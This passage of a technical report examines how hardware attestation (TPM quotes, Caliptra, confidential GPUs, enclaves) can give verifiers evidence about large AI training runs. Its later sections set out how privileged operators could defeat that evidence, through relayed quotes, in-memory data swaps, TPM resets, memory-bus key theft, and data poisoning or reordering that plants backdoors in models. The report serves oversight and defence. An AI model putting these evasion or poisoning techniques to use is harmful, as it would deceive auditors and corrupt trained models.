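The altered firmware changes S₂ even though the runtime firmware is the same, so the chip ends up with a different signing key. Chip B runs the same firmware as chip A but also has a different key, because its fuses contain a different secret. A PCR combines hashes in much the same way but starts from a public value, so anyone can calculate its result, whereas only chip A can calculate the 56.

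The verifier never sees these secrets, so Caliptra provides a chain of certificates that shows which firmware a key represents. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. That key certifies a second identity key, which certifies the first firmware's key, which certifies the runtime firmware's key. The firmware certificates contain the measurements, so the verifier can follow the chain from the manufacturer and compare each hash with a reference value.

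This arrangement also helps a chip recover from a flaw. An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware can steal S₂ but cannot compute S₁ from it. Once the owner installs corrected firmware, the hash changes and the chip derives a new S₂ that the attacker doesn't know. An auditor can then reject signatures from the old key. In version 2.0, each certificate also has a second signature that should withstand quantum computers, which could matter for training records that must remain credible for decades.

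### What Caliptra leaves to the manufacturer

Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, whereas outsiders have had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's root of trust from patents and experiments. But Caliptra's specification does not cover how a manufacturer places it in a chip, and it excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. An auditor therefore also needs assurance that the factory built the published design and connected it correctly.

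The chip also gets its identity at the factory. CHIPS Alliance warns that under version 1.0, someone positioned between a new chip and the manufacturer's signing system could submit their own certificate request and later impersonate Caliptra. Version 2.0 protects these requests against alteration. Buyers can also burn their own random values into the fuses when a chip arrives. The chip mixes these values into its second identity, so a thief who copied the factory secret cannot imitate it. This protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but it does little for a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner registers the new identity.

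Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. A developer that buys chips from another company therefore cannot install altered Caliptra firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Google can provide both signatures for a chip that it designs and uses in its own data centres. A verifier would still see the firmware's hash, but would need someone other than Google to judge whether that version was acceptable.

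No shipping accelerator is confirmed to contain Caliptra in the public statements from its main backers:

| Company | Public statement | Accelerator named |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Committed to Caliptra for its own cloud chips, and lists TPUs among the kinds of chips it serves | None |
| Microsoft | Committed to Caliptra for its own cloud chips | None |
| AMD | Committed to Caliptra for server chips | None |
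| NVIDIA | Contributes to the specification | None |

Google Cloud comes closest, since it describes Caliptra as supporting trust in firmware on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. But the description does not name a TPU generation, and it dates from September 2024, before Trillium was generally available. An auditor should get written confirmation that the exact chip model includes Caliptra. The auditor should also ask whether an outsider can request the chip's signed measurements, because a manufacturer could include Caliptra and use it only for internal checks, as Google does with Titan.

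Even with full access, Caliptra supports only the first claim, as a GPU's firmware report does.

### Joining a CPU enclave to an ordinary accelerator

Another approach leaves the accelerator unchanged and tries to extend the main processor's protection to it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes this design for accelerators that lack a confidential mode or have it switched off. The paper is about inference, but a training job could use the same design.

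The job starts in an enclave, an isolated and attested environment on the main processor. The enclave sends its attestation to a key service, which releases the key to the encrypted weights or data. The enclave decrypts them and sends them unencrypted to the accelerator, which cannot decrypt anything itself. The design therefore has to prevent anyone else from accessing the accelerator or its connection to the enclave.

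Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. In one, the processor or hypervisor lets only the enclave reach the accelerator. For example, it can reserve processor cores for the enclave and let only those cores send commands to the accelerator. It can also set up one-way areas of memory, so that the enclave can write inputs that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator can write outputs that only the enclave can read. In the other, the enclave is an entire virtual machine with the accelerator attached. This requires no special memory areas, but the verifier has to trust the whole operating system and every service that runs on it.

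Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". The verifier has to trust several parts that the enclave's attestation may not cover:

| Part | What could go wrong | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that reserves the accelerator | Another program gets access | Attestation of the processor or hypervisor, if it covers the feature |
| Connection to the accelerator | Someone reads or changes the data in transit | Physical inspection |
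| Accelerator firmware | It loads a second program that can read the first one's memory | A firmware report, if the chip can sign one |
| Debugging functions | An operator uses them to read the weights | The settings in that report, or a check by the enclave |
| Links between accelerators | Someone changes shared results | None from this design |
| Software in the enclave | It leaks data or accepts outside changes | Source code and a build that others can repeat |

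The links between accelerators make training harder to protect than inference. A small model can answer requests on a single accelerator, but in a large training run, thousands of them exchange results at every step. Each server would need its own enclave, and an altered result from one server could affect the weights on all the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as one device and leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis.

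An auditor who suspects the developer has to build the enclave's software from source and compare the hashes, as with AICert's disk image. If the build is not fully repeatable, the auditor can use tools that compare the finished program with the source, but this takes more work and leaves more room for error. The key service's policy also has to be updated to reject old versions with known flaws, because an attacker could otherwise start one, break into it and get the key.

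How much the design adds depends on the hardware. On an A100 server running a virtual machine encrypted with Intel or AMD technology, the CPU protects the program's memory from the hypervisor. But the A100 cannot read that encrypted memory, so batches of data and saved weights must pass through ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read and change. The verifier therefore gets a trustworthy record of the program on the CPU but much weaker assurance about the computation on the GPU.

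A Trainium2 instance with an attestable image is close to the version in which the whole virtual machine is the enclave. The verifier relies on AWS for the isolation, the chip's firmware and the links between chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that a company developing a model with dangerous capabilities might keep the weights inside an enclave from the start of training, so that even its own staff could not read them directly. They leave the design of such a system to future work. The system would have to protect the weights on every accelerator and link in the cluster, and whenever the job saved a checkpoint or restarted.

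## Joining evidence from many machines into the record of one run

A large model trains on thousands of servers at once, but each TPM, GPU and network card signs evidence only about itself. A TPM quote does not identify the training run, the other servers in it, or the GPUs in the same machine. A developer could start an approved image on 2,048 servers and leave them idle while another 2,048 train a model on undeclared data. The verifier would then receive 2,048 valid, accurate quotes from machines that did no training.

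To connect quotes to a run, the verifier has to establish where they came from, whether they cover the whole run, how they reflect machine replacements, and whether any machines are missing.

### The relay problem

A TPM's certificate shows that its key belongs to a genuine TPM, but doesn't show which computer contains that TPM. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes an attack that exploits this, called a cuckoo attack. Malicious software on one computer forwards the verifier's nonce to a second computer that started approved software. The second computer's TPM signs a quote, and the first computer returns the quote as its own.

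A developer that owns its training cluster can do this without malware. Server A starts the approved image and does nothing else, while server B runs an undeclared job and forwards every request to A. The developer needs one idle server for each server it wants to hide. The idle server needs the right main firmware, because PCR 0 would otherwise differ, but its GPUs don't have to work.

Parno found two obvious defences inadequate. Cutting the network connection does not help if the attacker has already extracted a TPM's key and copied it to the first computer. Timing the reply does not help because a TPM took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. Timing is no better a defence today, since Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, measured about 0.55 seconds for a quote from a hardware TPM.

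*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) distinguishes existence checking, which confirms that a genuine security module produced the evidence, from residence checking, which confirms that the module is inside the device in question. A quote provides only existence checking. According to Keylime's documentation, the TPM 2.0 standard requires someone to link the TPM to its machine before trusting a quote, but does not specify how. Keylime does not check this link by default. Its agent registers a server under a random or user-supplied name, and the registrar accepts that name.

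### Certificates that list a machine's parts

Among the remedies that seemed practical, Parno preferred a printed label on the case with a hash of the TPM's public key. An inspector in a data centre could use such labels if nobody had replaced them. A certificate from a third party avoids the visit, but that party then has to find out which TPM is in which machine.

A machine's manufacturer is well placed to know which components it contains, and can record them in a platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group defines this certificate and last updated the definition in January 2026. The certificate identifies the machine's TPM or other root of trust and can list its components by manufacturer, model and serial number. If the list includes the GPUs and network cards, a verifier can compare it with the identifiers in those devices' signed reports.

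The certificate describes the machine when it left the factory. After a repair or upgrade, someone issues a delta certificate that records the change. Any organisation can issue either kind, and the verifier decides whom to trust. A cluster that replaces hundreds of GPUs in a few months could need hundreds of delta certificates. If the developer's own technicians issue them, the verifier again has to trust the developer.

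A certificate also cannot show that a GPU is still in its original server. To check this, the approved host software can find the GPUs on its own internal connections, request their reports with the verifier's nonce, and extend a PCR with hashes of those reports before requesting a quote. This works only if the software does not forward the requests to other machines. An H100 with confidential mode off may be unable to sign a report. If so, the host can record only the serial number it reads from the GPU.

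### Keys that only the attested server holds

A relay is harder if a server needs a secret held by its attested software to take part in training. At each startup, the approved image can create a new key pair for network connections and extend a PCR with a hash of the public key, as AICert does with its certificate. The other servers then accept training traffic only from keys covered by valid quotes. If server B forwards its attestation requests to server A, the resulting quote covers A's network key, and B cannot join the run with that key because it lacks the private half.

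NVIDIA's cluster controller applies a similar rule when it withholds credentials from servers that fail its TPM check, but those credentials protect management traffic, not the results that GPUs exchange during training. Those results often pass directly between GPU memory and the network card, so software on the host cannot encrypt them. The network cards would have to encrypt them, with keys that the attested host supplies.

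*PRA-TLS* uses the main processor to test whether two programs are on the same machine. Each program has a component in an isolated part of the processor, and each component derives a key specific to its machine. One component encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker forwards the request to another genuine machine, the two keys differ and decryption fails.

### What "Proof of Cloud" binds together

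Rezabek and colleagues address a more elaborate relay, which they call a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs a confidential virtual machine on hardware they can tamper with, but forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in a cloud data centre, so the processor's report and the TPM's quote are both genuine but come from different machines.

Their solution for bare-metal servers combines Intel's TDX, which isolates the virtual machine, with TXT, which provides a dynamic launch:

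1. The dynamic launch measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the server's hardware TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers have the approved values. The hardware TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. The virtual machine includes the same hash in its own report, which Intel's attestation system signs.
4. The verifier checks that both sets of evidence identify the same key, that their measurements agree, and that the cloud provider certified the hardware TPM.

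The last check is important because PCRs identify software, not machines. Rezabek and colleagues stress that two servers with the same firmware and hypervisor have the same boot PCR values, so they use the TPM's certificate and a unique processor identifier to tell the machines apart. If an attacker forwards requests to a server that runs the approved software, that server's key will still work. The verifier then needs either a list that pairs each processor with its TPM or confidence that the approved hypervisor refuses requests from other machines.

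The whole check takes roughly 0.6 seconds. Of the five cloud providers compared, only Google fully supported the bare-metal version. The method is also of limited use for older training servers, since most A100 systems have processors that predate TDX. The method binds the virtual machine to the host but doesn't cover the GPU, so the verifier still needs the host software to identify the accelerators.

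*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler link that does not use a TPM. Intel's and AMD's confidential computing evidence contains an identifier unique to each processor. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate over that identifier, and the verifier compares the certificate with the evidence. This adds about 5 milliseconds to an ordinary check. When the organisation sells or retires a machine, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the processor's maker.

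The design assumes that the organisation is trustworthy. It would suit a developer that rents servers from a cloud company the verifier trusts, but a developer with its own data centre would be vouching for itself. Sakurai compares the design with the registry of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations record where processors are. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and adding it requires a majority vote. Sakurai treats these steps as extra work that a single trusted organisation can avoid, but they are a reason for a regulator who suspects the owner to prefer the registry.

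Virtual TPMs need one more safeguard, because a malicious hypervisor can copy a virtual machine together with its TPM. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry of attestation keys, where a verifier could notice the same key on two machines.

### Restarts between two checks

A fresh nonce proves that the TPM signed recently, but the server took its boot measurements when it last started, perhaps weeks earlier. Their age alone is not a problem, because the boot registers keep them until the next reset. However, between two checks, a server could restart into another system and then restart into the approved one. The reset count would then rise by two, while the run's record would contain at most one new startup.

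tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines the count as the number of resets since the last TPM2_Clear, a command that erases the owner's keys and settings from the TPM. A developer could use this command to hide restarts by returning the count to zero, so a verifier should treat any fall in the count as an unexplained gap.

The TPM's clock helps to interpret a gap because it advances only while the TPM has power. If it has advanced by nearly 24 hours between two daily checks, a long repair with the power off cannot explain the missing startup. Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* documents another command, which signs the clock, the reset count and the time since the TPM last started. A verifier can use that last value to work out when each startup happened and compare it with the developer's record.

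Reset counts reveal restarts even if the checks are days apart. Frequent checks mainly help to catch changes made without a restart and to shorten the gap in evidence when a server fails. A crash erases the registers, so the evidence ends at the last quote. Checking every 10 minutes leaves at most 10 minutes uncovered on that server before each crash, while the gap could be almost a day with daily checks.

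One random number can serve a whole round of checks. The verifier issues *r*, and each server asks its TPM to sign

n_i = H(*r* ‖ *i* ‖ *E*)

where *i* is the server's number in the inventory and *E* is the latest entry in the run's checkpoint chain. This ties the quote to a time, a server number and a run. An idle server could still include the right *E*, so the formula prevents a developer from reusing quotes from another run but does not prove that the server worked on this one.

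### Replaced servers in the Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows how often a large training run can be interrupted. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, with eight in each server. During 54 days of this run, it recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. A single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. Automation handled all but three of the interruptions without significant human help.

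| Cause | Interruptions | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in GPUs or other server parts | 289 | Enrolment of any replacement server or part |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | A new quote and component list |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | Evidence from any replacement switch |
| Software faults, dependencies and communication timeouts | 63 | The hash of any corrected program |
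| Planned maintenance and changes | 47 | New reference values, settings or dataset hash |

If each of the 289 faults had brought in a different server, the run would have used 2,337 servers, though only 2,048 worked at any one time. A list of the servers present at the start and end would then omit many of those that contributed to the weights.

The record has to follow each replacement without delaying the restart:

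1. The operator enrols standby servers in advance, checking their TPM keys, components and startup measurements.
2. When a server fails, the job scheduler records the failed server, its replacement, the time and the cause.
3. The servers load the last checkpoint, and the training service confirms that its hash matches the chain.
4. The verifier stops accepting the failed server's key until someone has repaired and checked the machine.

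Without the fourth step, a developer could claim a server was broken, keep it running the approved image, and use its TPM to produce attestations that pass as another machine's.

Meta also upgraded firmware and Linux kernels during the run, so a verifier would have needed new reference values before each upgrade. Meta changed the training itself too. It doubled the batch size twice, adjusted the data mixture and lengthened the model's context in six stages. At the end, it averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained model. A chain in which each entry has one predecessor cannot represent this averaging, so the last entry should contain the hashes of all the averaged checkpoints and of the program that combined them.

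Engineers also interrupt jobs to change the code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions across the company's language model training jobs in three months, mainly to improve performance or test new configurations. An auditor can approve a series of code versions and check which steps used each one. A record that allows only one approved program for a whole run would not accommodate these changes.

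### Runs that continue while servers leave and return

More recent systems do not always stop when a machine fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure stopped all the GPUs for 10 minutes, they would spend 44 percent of the time training. Meta therefore divides the GPUs into replicas, groups of thousands that each hold a copy of the model and process different data. When a GPU fails, its replica goes offline and the others continue, which raises useful training time to 80 percent.

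A returning replica copies the current weights directly from GPUs in the other replicas. It contributes a gradient of zero (no correction to the weights) for the step it missed and receives the others' combined correction, so all the replicas have the same weights again.

When a replica rejoins without a restart, the record has no clean break at that point. A hash of the checkpoint in storage does not cover weights that pass from one GPU to another, so the returning replica should hash the weights it received and compare the result with a healthy replica's hash for the same step. The record also needs an updated list of active replicas whenever one leaves or returns. At one failure every 18 minutes, a 54-day run would have 4,320 departures and about as many returns, which is a manageable number of entries.

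Such a membership record would also help the developer's engineers. In an earlier job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by invalid or silently corrupted numbers to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. A server with faulty arithmetic can pass every firmware and software check, but engineers can use the membership record to find which training steps it may have affected.

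### Machines that send no evidence

A verifier can check every enrolled server and still miss most of the computation, because it receives no quotes from machines outside the scheme. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,576 GPUs, but the run used at most 16,384. The remaining 8,192 GPUs, in 1,024 servers, were on the same network. This is not suspicious, since large clusters normally run several jobs. But if a developer used the remaining GPUs for an undeclared model at the same speed, that model would receive half as much computation as the declared one, and the evidence from the 2,048 enrolled servers would be unchanged.

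An inventory makes such machines visible. Someone independent of the developer would list every accelerator server at the site, with its TPM key, processor and GPU identifiers, and network port. In each round of checks, every server on the list would have to be in the run, in another declared job, under repair or switched off. If the developer claims that a server was off, the verifier could check the TPM clock in that server's next quote, which should not have advanced while the server was off. The list needs physical inspection because no remote check can reveal a server that the developer left out.

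If the network switches carry training traffic only for enrolled servers, an unlisted machine cannot contribute results to the run directly. The verifier then has to check the switches too. In Meta's cluster, one switch connected the two servers in each rack, so at least 1,024 rack switches served the run. Fedorkow and colleagues' TPM procedure covers switches and routers, but the verifier also needs the switches' settings, which the developer's administrators would normally control.

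A developer could also use the storage system to copy a checkpoint to an unlisted cluster and train a secret branch there, which the checkpoint chain would not show. Such systems can be large, and Llama 3's had 7,500 servers of its own. An inventory and strict network rules can support a claim that no undeclared training took place at one site during a stated period, but they do not cover another data centre or training before the inventory began.

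### How much evidence to keep

With one quote from each server every 10 minutes, the Llama 3 period would have 7,776 rounds:

2,048 × 6 × 24 × 54 = 15,925,248 quotes

At 0.55 seconds per quote, a hardware TPM would spend about 71 minutes signing over the 54 days, or less than 0.1 percent of its time. Virtual TPMs took about 0.3 seconds per quote in tests by Rezabek and colleagues, which would reduce the total to 39 minutes. The GPUs can continue training while the TPM signs. The verifier would receive an average of 3.4 quotes per second, a light load for one ordinary server.

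The evidence also takes little storage if the servers send each log only once. At an assumed 1 kilobyte per quote, all the quotes take up 16 gigabytes. Adding a 100-kilobyte boot log to each quote would bring the total to about 1.6 terabytes, but the boot log changes only when a server restarts, so one log per startup is enough. Even if every server had restarted after each of the 466 interruptions, those logs would take up 96 gigabytes.

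The archive should therefore contain:

- every quote, with the random number for its round,
- one boot log for each startup, and later additions to the IMA and training logs,
- device reports from each startup and repair,
- entries for checkpoints, settings and changes of server,
- the certificates, revocation lists and reference values in force at the time.

If two quotes from a server have the same reset count and the same value in a boot register, that register cannot have changed between them, so any quotes in between are redundant for that register. Those quotes may still show when the registers for IMA and the training job changed, however, and deleting them would save only a few gigabytes.

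The developer can hold the archive if an outside party keeps a record that would reveal later alterations. After each round, the verifier combines the hashes of all 2,048 quotes in a hash tree and sends the 32-byte root to the outside party. The roots for the whole period total about 249 kilobytes. To check any quote later, an auditor needs the quote, 11 other hashes from its tree and the stored root.

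## Tampering by privileged operators that the measurements do not show

Storing hashes with an outside party stops a developer from rewriting the evidence after the run, but it doesn't protect the run itself. A measurement describes software or data at one moment. Someone with enough access can change the job afterward, or send the TPM false measurements from the start. The archived evidence can then be complete and correctly signed but still describe training that did not happen.

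### Administrators who change a running job

Root can normally attach a debugging tool to another program and change its memory. *TPM-Attest* found that IMA does not record such changes. An administrator who takes control of the kernel can also stop IMA from recording further events. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) states that even this attacker cannot remove earlier entries from the register. If the administrator took control by loading an unapproved kernel module, the log should therefore contain the module's hash. Exploiting a flaw in an approved program may give the same control without creating a new entry.

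Gu and colleagues point out that when confidential mode is off, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. An administrator could therefore alter the weights during training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this kind of change, made after a system has verified the model, as a threat.

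Some attackers may not need administrator rights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU from the A100's generation. An ordinary user's program gained access to other programs' GPU memory. It then changed a single branch of NVIDIA's matrix library in that memory, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 percent to zero. The library's file on disk, which IMA measures, did not change.

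The researchers had turned off the GPU's error correction, as some cloud providers do by default on this model. They knew of no Rowhammer attack on the stacked memory in data centre GPUs such as the A100, so the result raises the possibility that training clusters are vulnerable but does not prove it. NVIDIA responded that it might update its security notice.

### Training data swapped in memory

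Suppose a developer declares a dataset of licensed books and trains on an A100 server running ordinary Linux. The training service loads each shard into memory, checks its hash against the dataset's hash tree and records it. An administrator then replaces some of the licensed books in memory with pirated ones before the data reaches the GPU. The administrator uses the server's approved Python interpreter to run a script that IMA's policy does not cover, so no unapproved file appears in the log.

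The toy hash divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The shard's hash is 25, so the TPM changes the job's register from 00 to 25. Training on the licensed books would have produced weights with the hash 52, and the register would have ended at 30. After the swap, the program produces weights with the hash 61, and the register ends at 39. The service truthfully reports the hashes 25 and 61 in its log, so the verifier's replay also ends at 39.

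| Check | Result | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quote's signature and nonce | Valid | A genuine TPM signed it on request |
| Boot registers | Match | The approved kernel started |
| IMA log | Matches PCR 10, with no unapproved files | The swap changed memory, not a measured file |
| Dataset hash | Matches | The service hashed the shard before the swap |
| Checkpoint hash | Matches | The service hashed the weights it saved |
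| Checkpoint chain after a restart | Matches | The service loads the same weights it saved |
| Reset count and clock | No gap | The server did not restart during the swap |

The verifier could notice the swap only by knowing that the weights should have hashed to 52, and even an honest run has no predictable result. Hashing the shard again after use would reveal the swap unless the administrator had already put the licensed books back.

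A saboteur might need to change very little of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when a model encounters a trigger. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, so a larger dataset does not dilute the attack.

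An operator may even be able to tamper with a run just by changing the order of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes planting backdoors by choosing the order in which models read unmodified training data. Most models needed only three to five reordered batches. PAL\*M's multiset hash would not reveal this attack, and a recorded random seed shows only the order the program was supposed to use, which may differ from the order in which the data reached the GPU.

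### Resetting the TPM from software

The data swap leaves the record of startup accurate, but on some machines software can falsify that record too. *TPM GPIO fail* describes a weakness in Intel machines with a separate TPM chip, where software can make the chipset send the TPM a reset signal while the computer keeps running. The boot registers return to their starting values, and the software can then fill them with the measurements of an approved startup. According to a summary of a talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference (2024), this works for an attacker who controls the system "in any state".

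Intel's chipsets let the firmware lock the relevant pins during startup, so computer makers can prevent the attack. However, Kukri (2025), in *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms*, reported that many boards from one older Intel generation remained vulnerable under coreboot, an open-source firmware, even with the lock selected. An auditor of a bare-metal cluster should ask the server's manufacturer whether its firmware locks these pins and how it tested the lock.

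*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to reset and forge PCRs when a computer goes in and out of sleep mode. One exploited a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification, which the researchers reported to several manufacturers. The other exploited a bug in tboot, a widely used launcher for Intel's TXT, for which they supplied a patch. Training servers have little reason to sleep, so a strict image can disable sleep mode.

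A forged startup may still leave a trace, since resetting the TPM should raise its reset count. A verifier who compares the count with the run's record could notice an extra startup, although the developer might blame a hardware fault. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* proposes that the verifier also issue a secret after each restart. The server adds the secret to a register and immediately deletes its copy. An attacker who clears the register cannot rebuild its value without asking for a new secret, which reveals the reset. The method does not help if the server's first startup was forged.

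### Hypervisor operators

A hypervisor operator can make the same data swap from outside the virtual machine by pausing it, changing its memory and resuming it. A locked image and a strict IMA policy inside the machine do not prevent this. The operator also controls the virtual TPM and could sign false quotes without changing the training job.

Keylime warns that no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs. Its developers originally relied on a design in which the server's hardware TPM attested to each virtual TPM, but support for it never extended beyond the older TPM 1.2 standard. Most hypervisors' virtual TPMs no longer have this link to hardware.

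Measuring the hypervisor with a dynamic launch can restore the link if the launch code is sound. *Attacking Intel TXT® via SINIT code execution hijacking* (Rutkowska, 2011) describes a flaw in the module that measures the hypervisor during a TXT launch. An attacker who could run code before the launch could start any hypervisor and still produce the register values of a trusted one. The processor measures the module before running it, so a verifier can reject the flawed version by its hash, but only after someone has found the flaw.

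These attacks matter most when the developer runs the hypervisor or owns the cloud company that does.

### Approved firmware with flaws

Measured boot identifies startup code but does not test it for flaws. An attacker who uses a bug to take over an approved boot loader after the firmware has correctly measured it can send the TPM the approved kernel's hash and then start a different kernel. In the toy example of startup, the register would go through the same values as with the approved software: 41, 43 and 03.

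The verifier can reject an old loader with a known flaw by its hash, even if Secure Boot still accepts it, but a loader with an unknown flaw passes both checks. A bug found in 2028 could therefore weaken the evidence from a 2026 run, and an auditor would have to ask who could have exploited it at the time of the run.

Flaws in the server's main firmware can also let an attacker run code before the firmware asks for a password. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) cites LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that reads image files for the graphics drivers, and CVE-2025-3052, which involves settings in the firmware's permanent memory. A malicious image or setting that the firmware does not measure will not appear in the event log.

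Replaying the event log cannot reveal a component that nobody measured, because the component is missing from both the log and the quote, so the two still agree. *TPMSpy* (2026) presents a method of tracing the commands that a computer sends to its TPM during startup. This method can confirm that the log includes every measurement the TPM received, but not that every component was measured.

### Owners with physical access

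An owner who opens the server can reset a separate TPM chip directly. Werling, Zahin and Seifert did this on a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop and a desktop with an ASRock B850 Pro board. They needed under 10 minutes of physical access and little more than jumper cables to recreate the register values of an approved Windows startup and decrypt the disk.

They did not test servers or quotes, but a TPM signs whatever its registers contain, so the same method should also produce false quotes. The weakness has been known since 2004, when Bernhard Kauer found that software could reset an early TPM without resetting the computer. Encrypting the TPM's connection does not prevent the attack, because the attacker controls the software at the other end. An attacker can also alter the traffic on the connection. The security firm NCC Group built a device called TPM Genie that sits between the processor and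 the TPM and replaces measurements before they reach the TPM.

Werling and colleagues recommend TPMs inside the main processor, which have no exposed connection, but these have other weaknesses. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (*faulTPM*, 2023) attacked AMD's firmware TPM by briefly disturbing the processor's supply voltage. With equipment costing less than 200 dollars and two to three hours of access, they could extract a secret unique to the chip and use it to obtain the TPM's entire stored state.

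That state includes private keys, so an owner could probably sign quotes without using the TPM. Jacob and colleagues demonstrated the attack against disk encryption on three Ryzen laptop and desktop systems. The voltage technique came from earlier work on AMD's EPYC server processors, so an auditor should not assume that servers are immune.

Firmware TPMs usually keep their state in a flash memory chip on the server board. Encryption prevents the owner from reading or editing that state, but the owner may be able to restore an older copy. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) did this on recent AMD and Intel laptops to reset the TPM's count of wrong PIN guesses, which let them find a four-digit Windows PIN in at most 40 hours instead of 69 days. None of the manufacturers has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length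 to six digits.

This attack does not forge PCR values, but it might weaken evidence about training by letting an owner restore an earlier TPM reset count to hide a restart. The count also has to survive a power cut, so it is probably part of the same stored state. The *Hello Again* experiments did not test restoring the count.

Without confidential mode, data also crosses the PCIe connection to the GPU unencrypted. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed models by monitoring PCIe and memory traffic. Such an attack would defeat a claim that nobody copied the weights. A device that altered the traffic could replace training data without access to the server's software.

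The size of a cluster gives some protection against manual tampering. At 10 minutes per server, resetting the TPMs in 2,048 servers by hand would take about 341 hours, and the owner would have to repeat the work after every restart. But an owner could install permanent wiring, or use software that can reset the TPM without anyone visiting the server.

### What GPU confidential computing blocks

GPU confidential computing prevents several of these attacks, but not those that start inside the protected virtual machine or with physical access to the server:

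| Attacker | A100 server with TPM evidence | GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Can change the job's memory and the GPU's memory | Cannot reach the protected memory |
| Hypervisor operator | Can change both and forge a virtual TPM's quotes | Cannot reach the protected memory |
| Someone who controls the host's firmware | Can start an altered system and report an approved one | Cannot reach the protected memory |
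| Administrator inside the virtual machine | Can change the job unless the image prevents it | Can change the job unless the image prevents it |
| Dishonest training program | Can use or report false data | Can use or report false data |
| Owner with physical access | Can reset the TPM or alter its traffic | Can forge the processor's report with a stolen key |

Gu and colleagues tested the barrier on an H100 by reading its main register space from the host in about 4.2 million steps. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of them do. They also found that some information about commands to the GPU remained unencrypted. A malicious host might change this information to reorder, repeat or omit commands, which could partly undermine the computation. They reported these findings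 to NVIDIA. The barrier is still far stronger than that of an ordinary GPU, where the host can write to the weights directly.

Confidential computing does not protect a training run from tampering inside the virtual machine. The machine has full control of the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it, or logs in with the developer's permission, can swap the training data as easily as on the A100 server. If nobody has examined its code, an approved program can also read licensed books, report their hash and train the model on other data.

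Physical attacks can defeat the attestation itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. The researchers used these repetitions to recover a key that signs attestation evidence from a fifth-generation Xeon server that Intel rated as fully up to date.

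With that key, they could sign reports for software that ran without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while the job ran unprotected, by presenting the report of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. This is a form of the relay problem. Because the stolen key can sign a report for any processor, opening one server might be enough to fake evidence about many. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations.

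The manufacturers do not plan to fix this on current chips. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption. Intel (2025) considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. PAL\*M has the same limit, since Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude devices on the memory connection and swapped GPUs from the attacks they consider. A regulator who suspects the hardware's owner therefore needs physical inspection with either kind of evidence.

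### Removing access

The administrator who swapped the books needed an account on the server, permission to change another program's memory, and a tool for doing it. Removing any one of these would have stopped the swap.

An image with no shell or remote login leaves administrators no account to log in to. Google's TPU platform and AWS's sample image both take this approach. It is the best defence against a developer's own administrators because it does not depend on predicting which tool they would use. However, engineers can no longer log in to investigate a stalled job and have to rely on the logs and performance figures that the image sends out.

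If administrators must keep their accounts, kernel lockdown, which has been part of Linux since version 5.4, can restrict what root can do. The Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists what it blocks, including access to kernel memory, unsigned kernel modules, switching to an unsigned kernel without a normal restart, and direct access to devices over PCIe. The last restriction should close the direct route to GPU memory, though NVIDIA's driver still has access. Matthew Garrett, who worked on lockdown for seven years, explained on his blog mjg59 in 2020 that verifying the boot chain achieves much less if root can then modify the running kernel.

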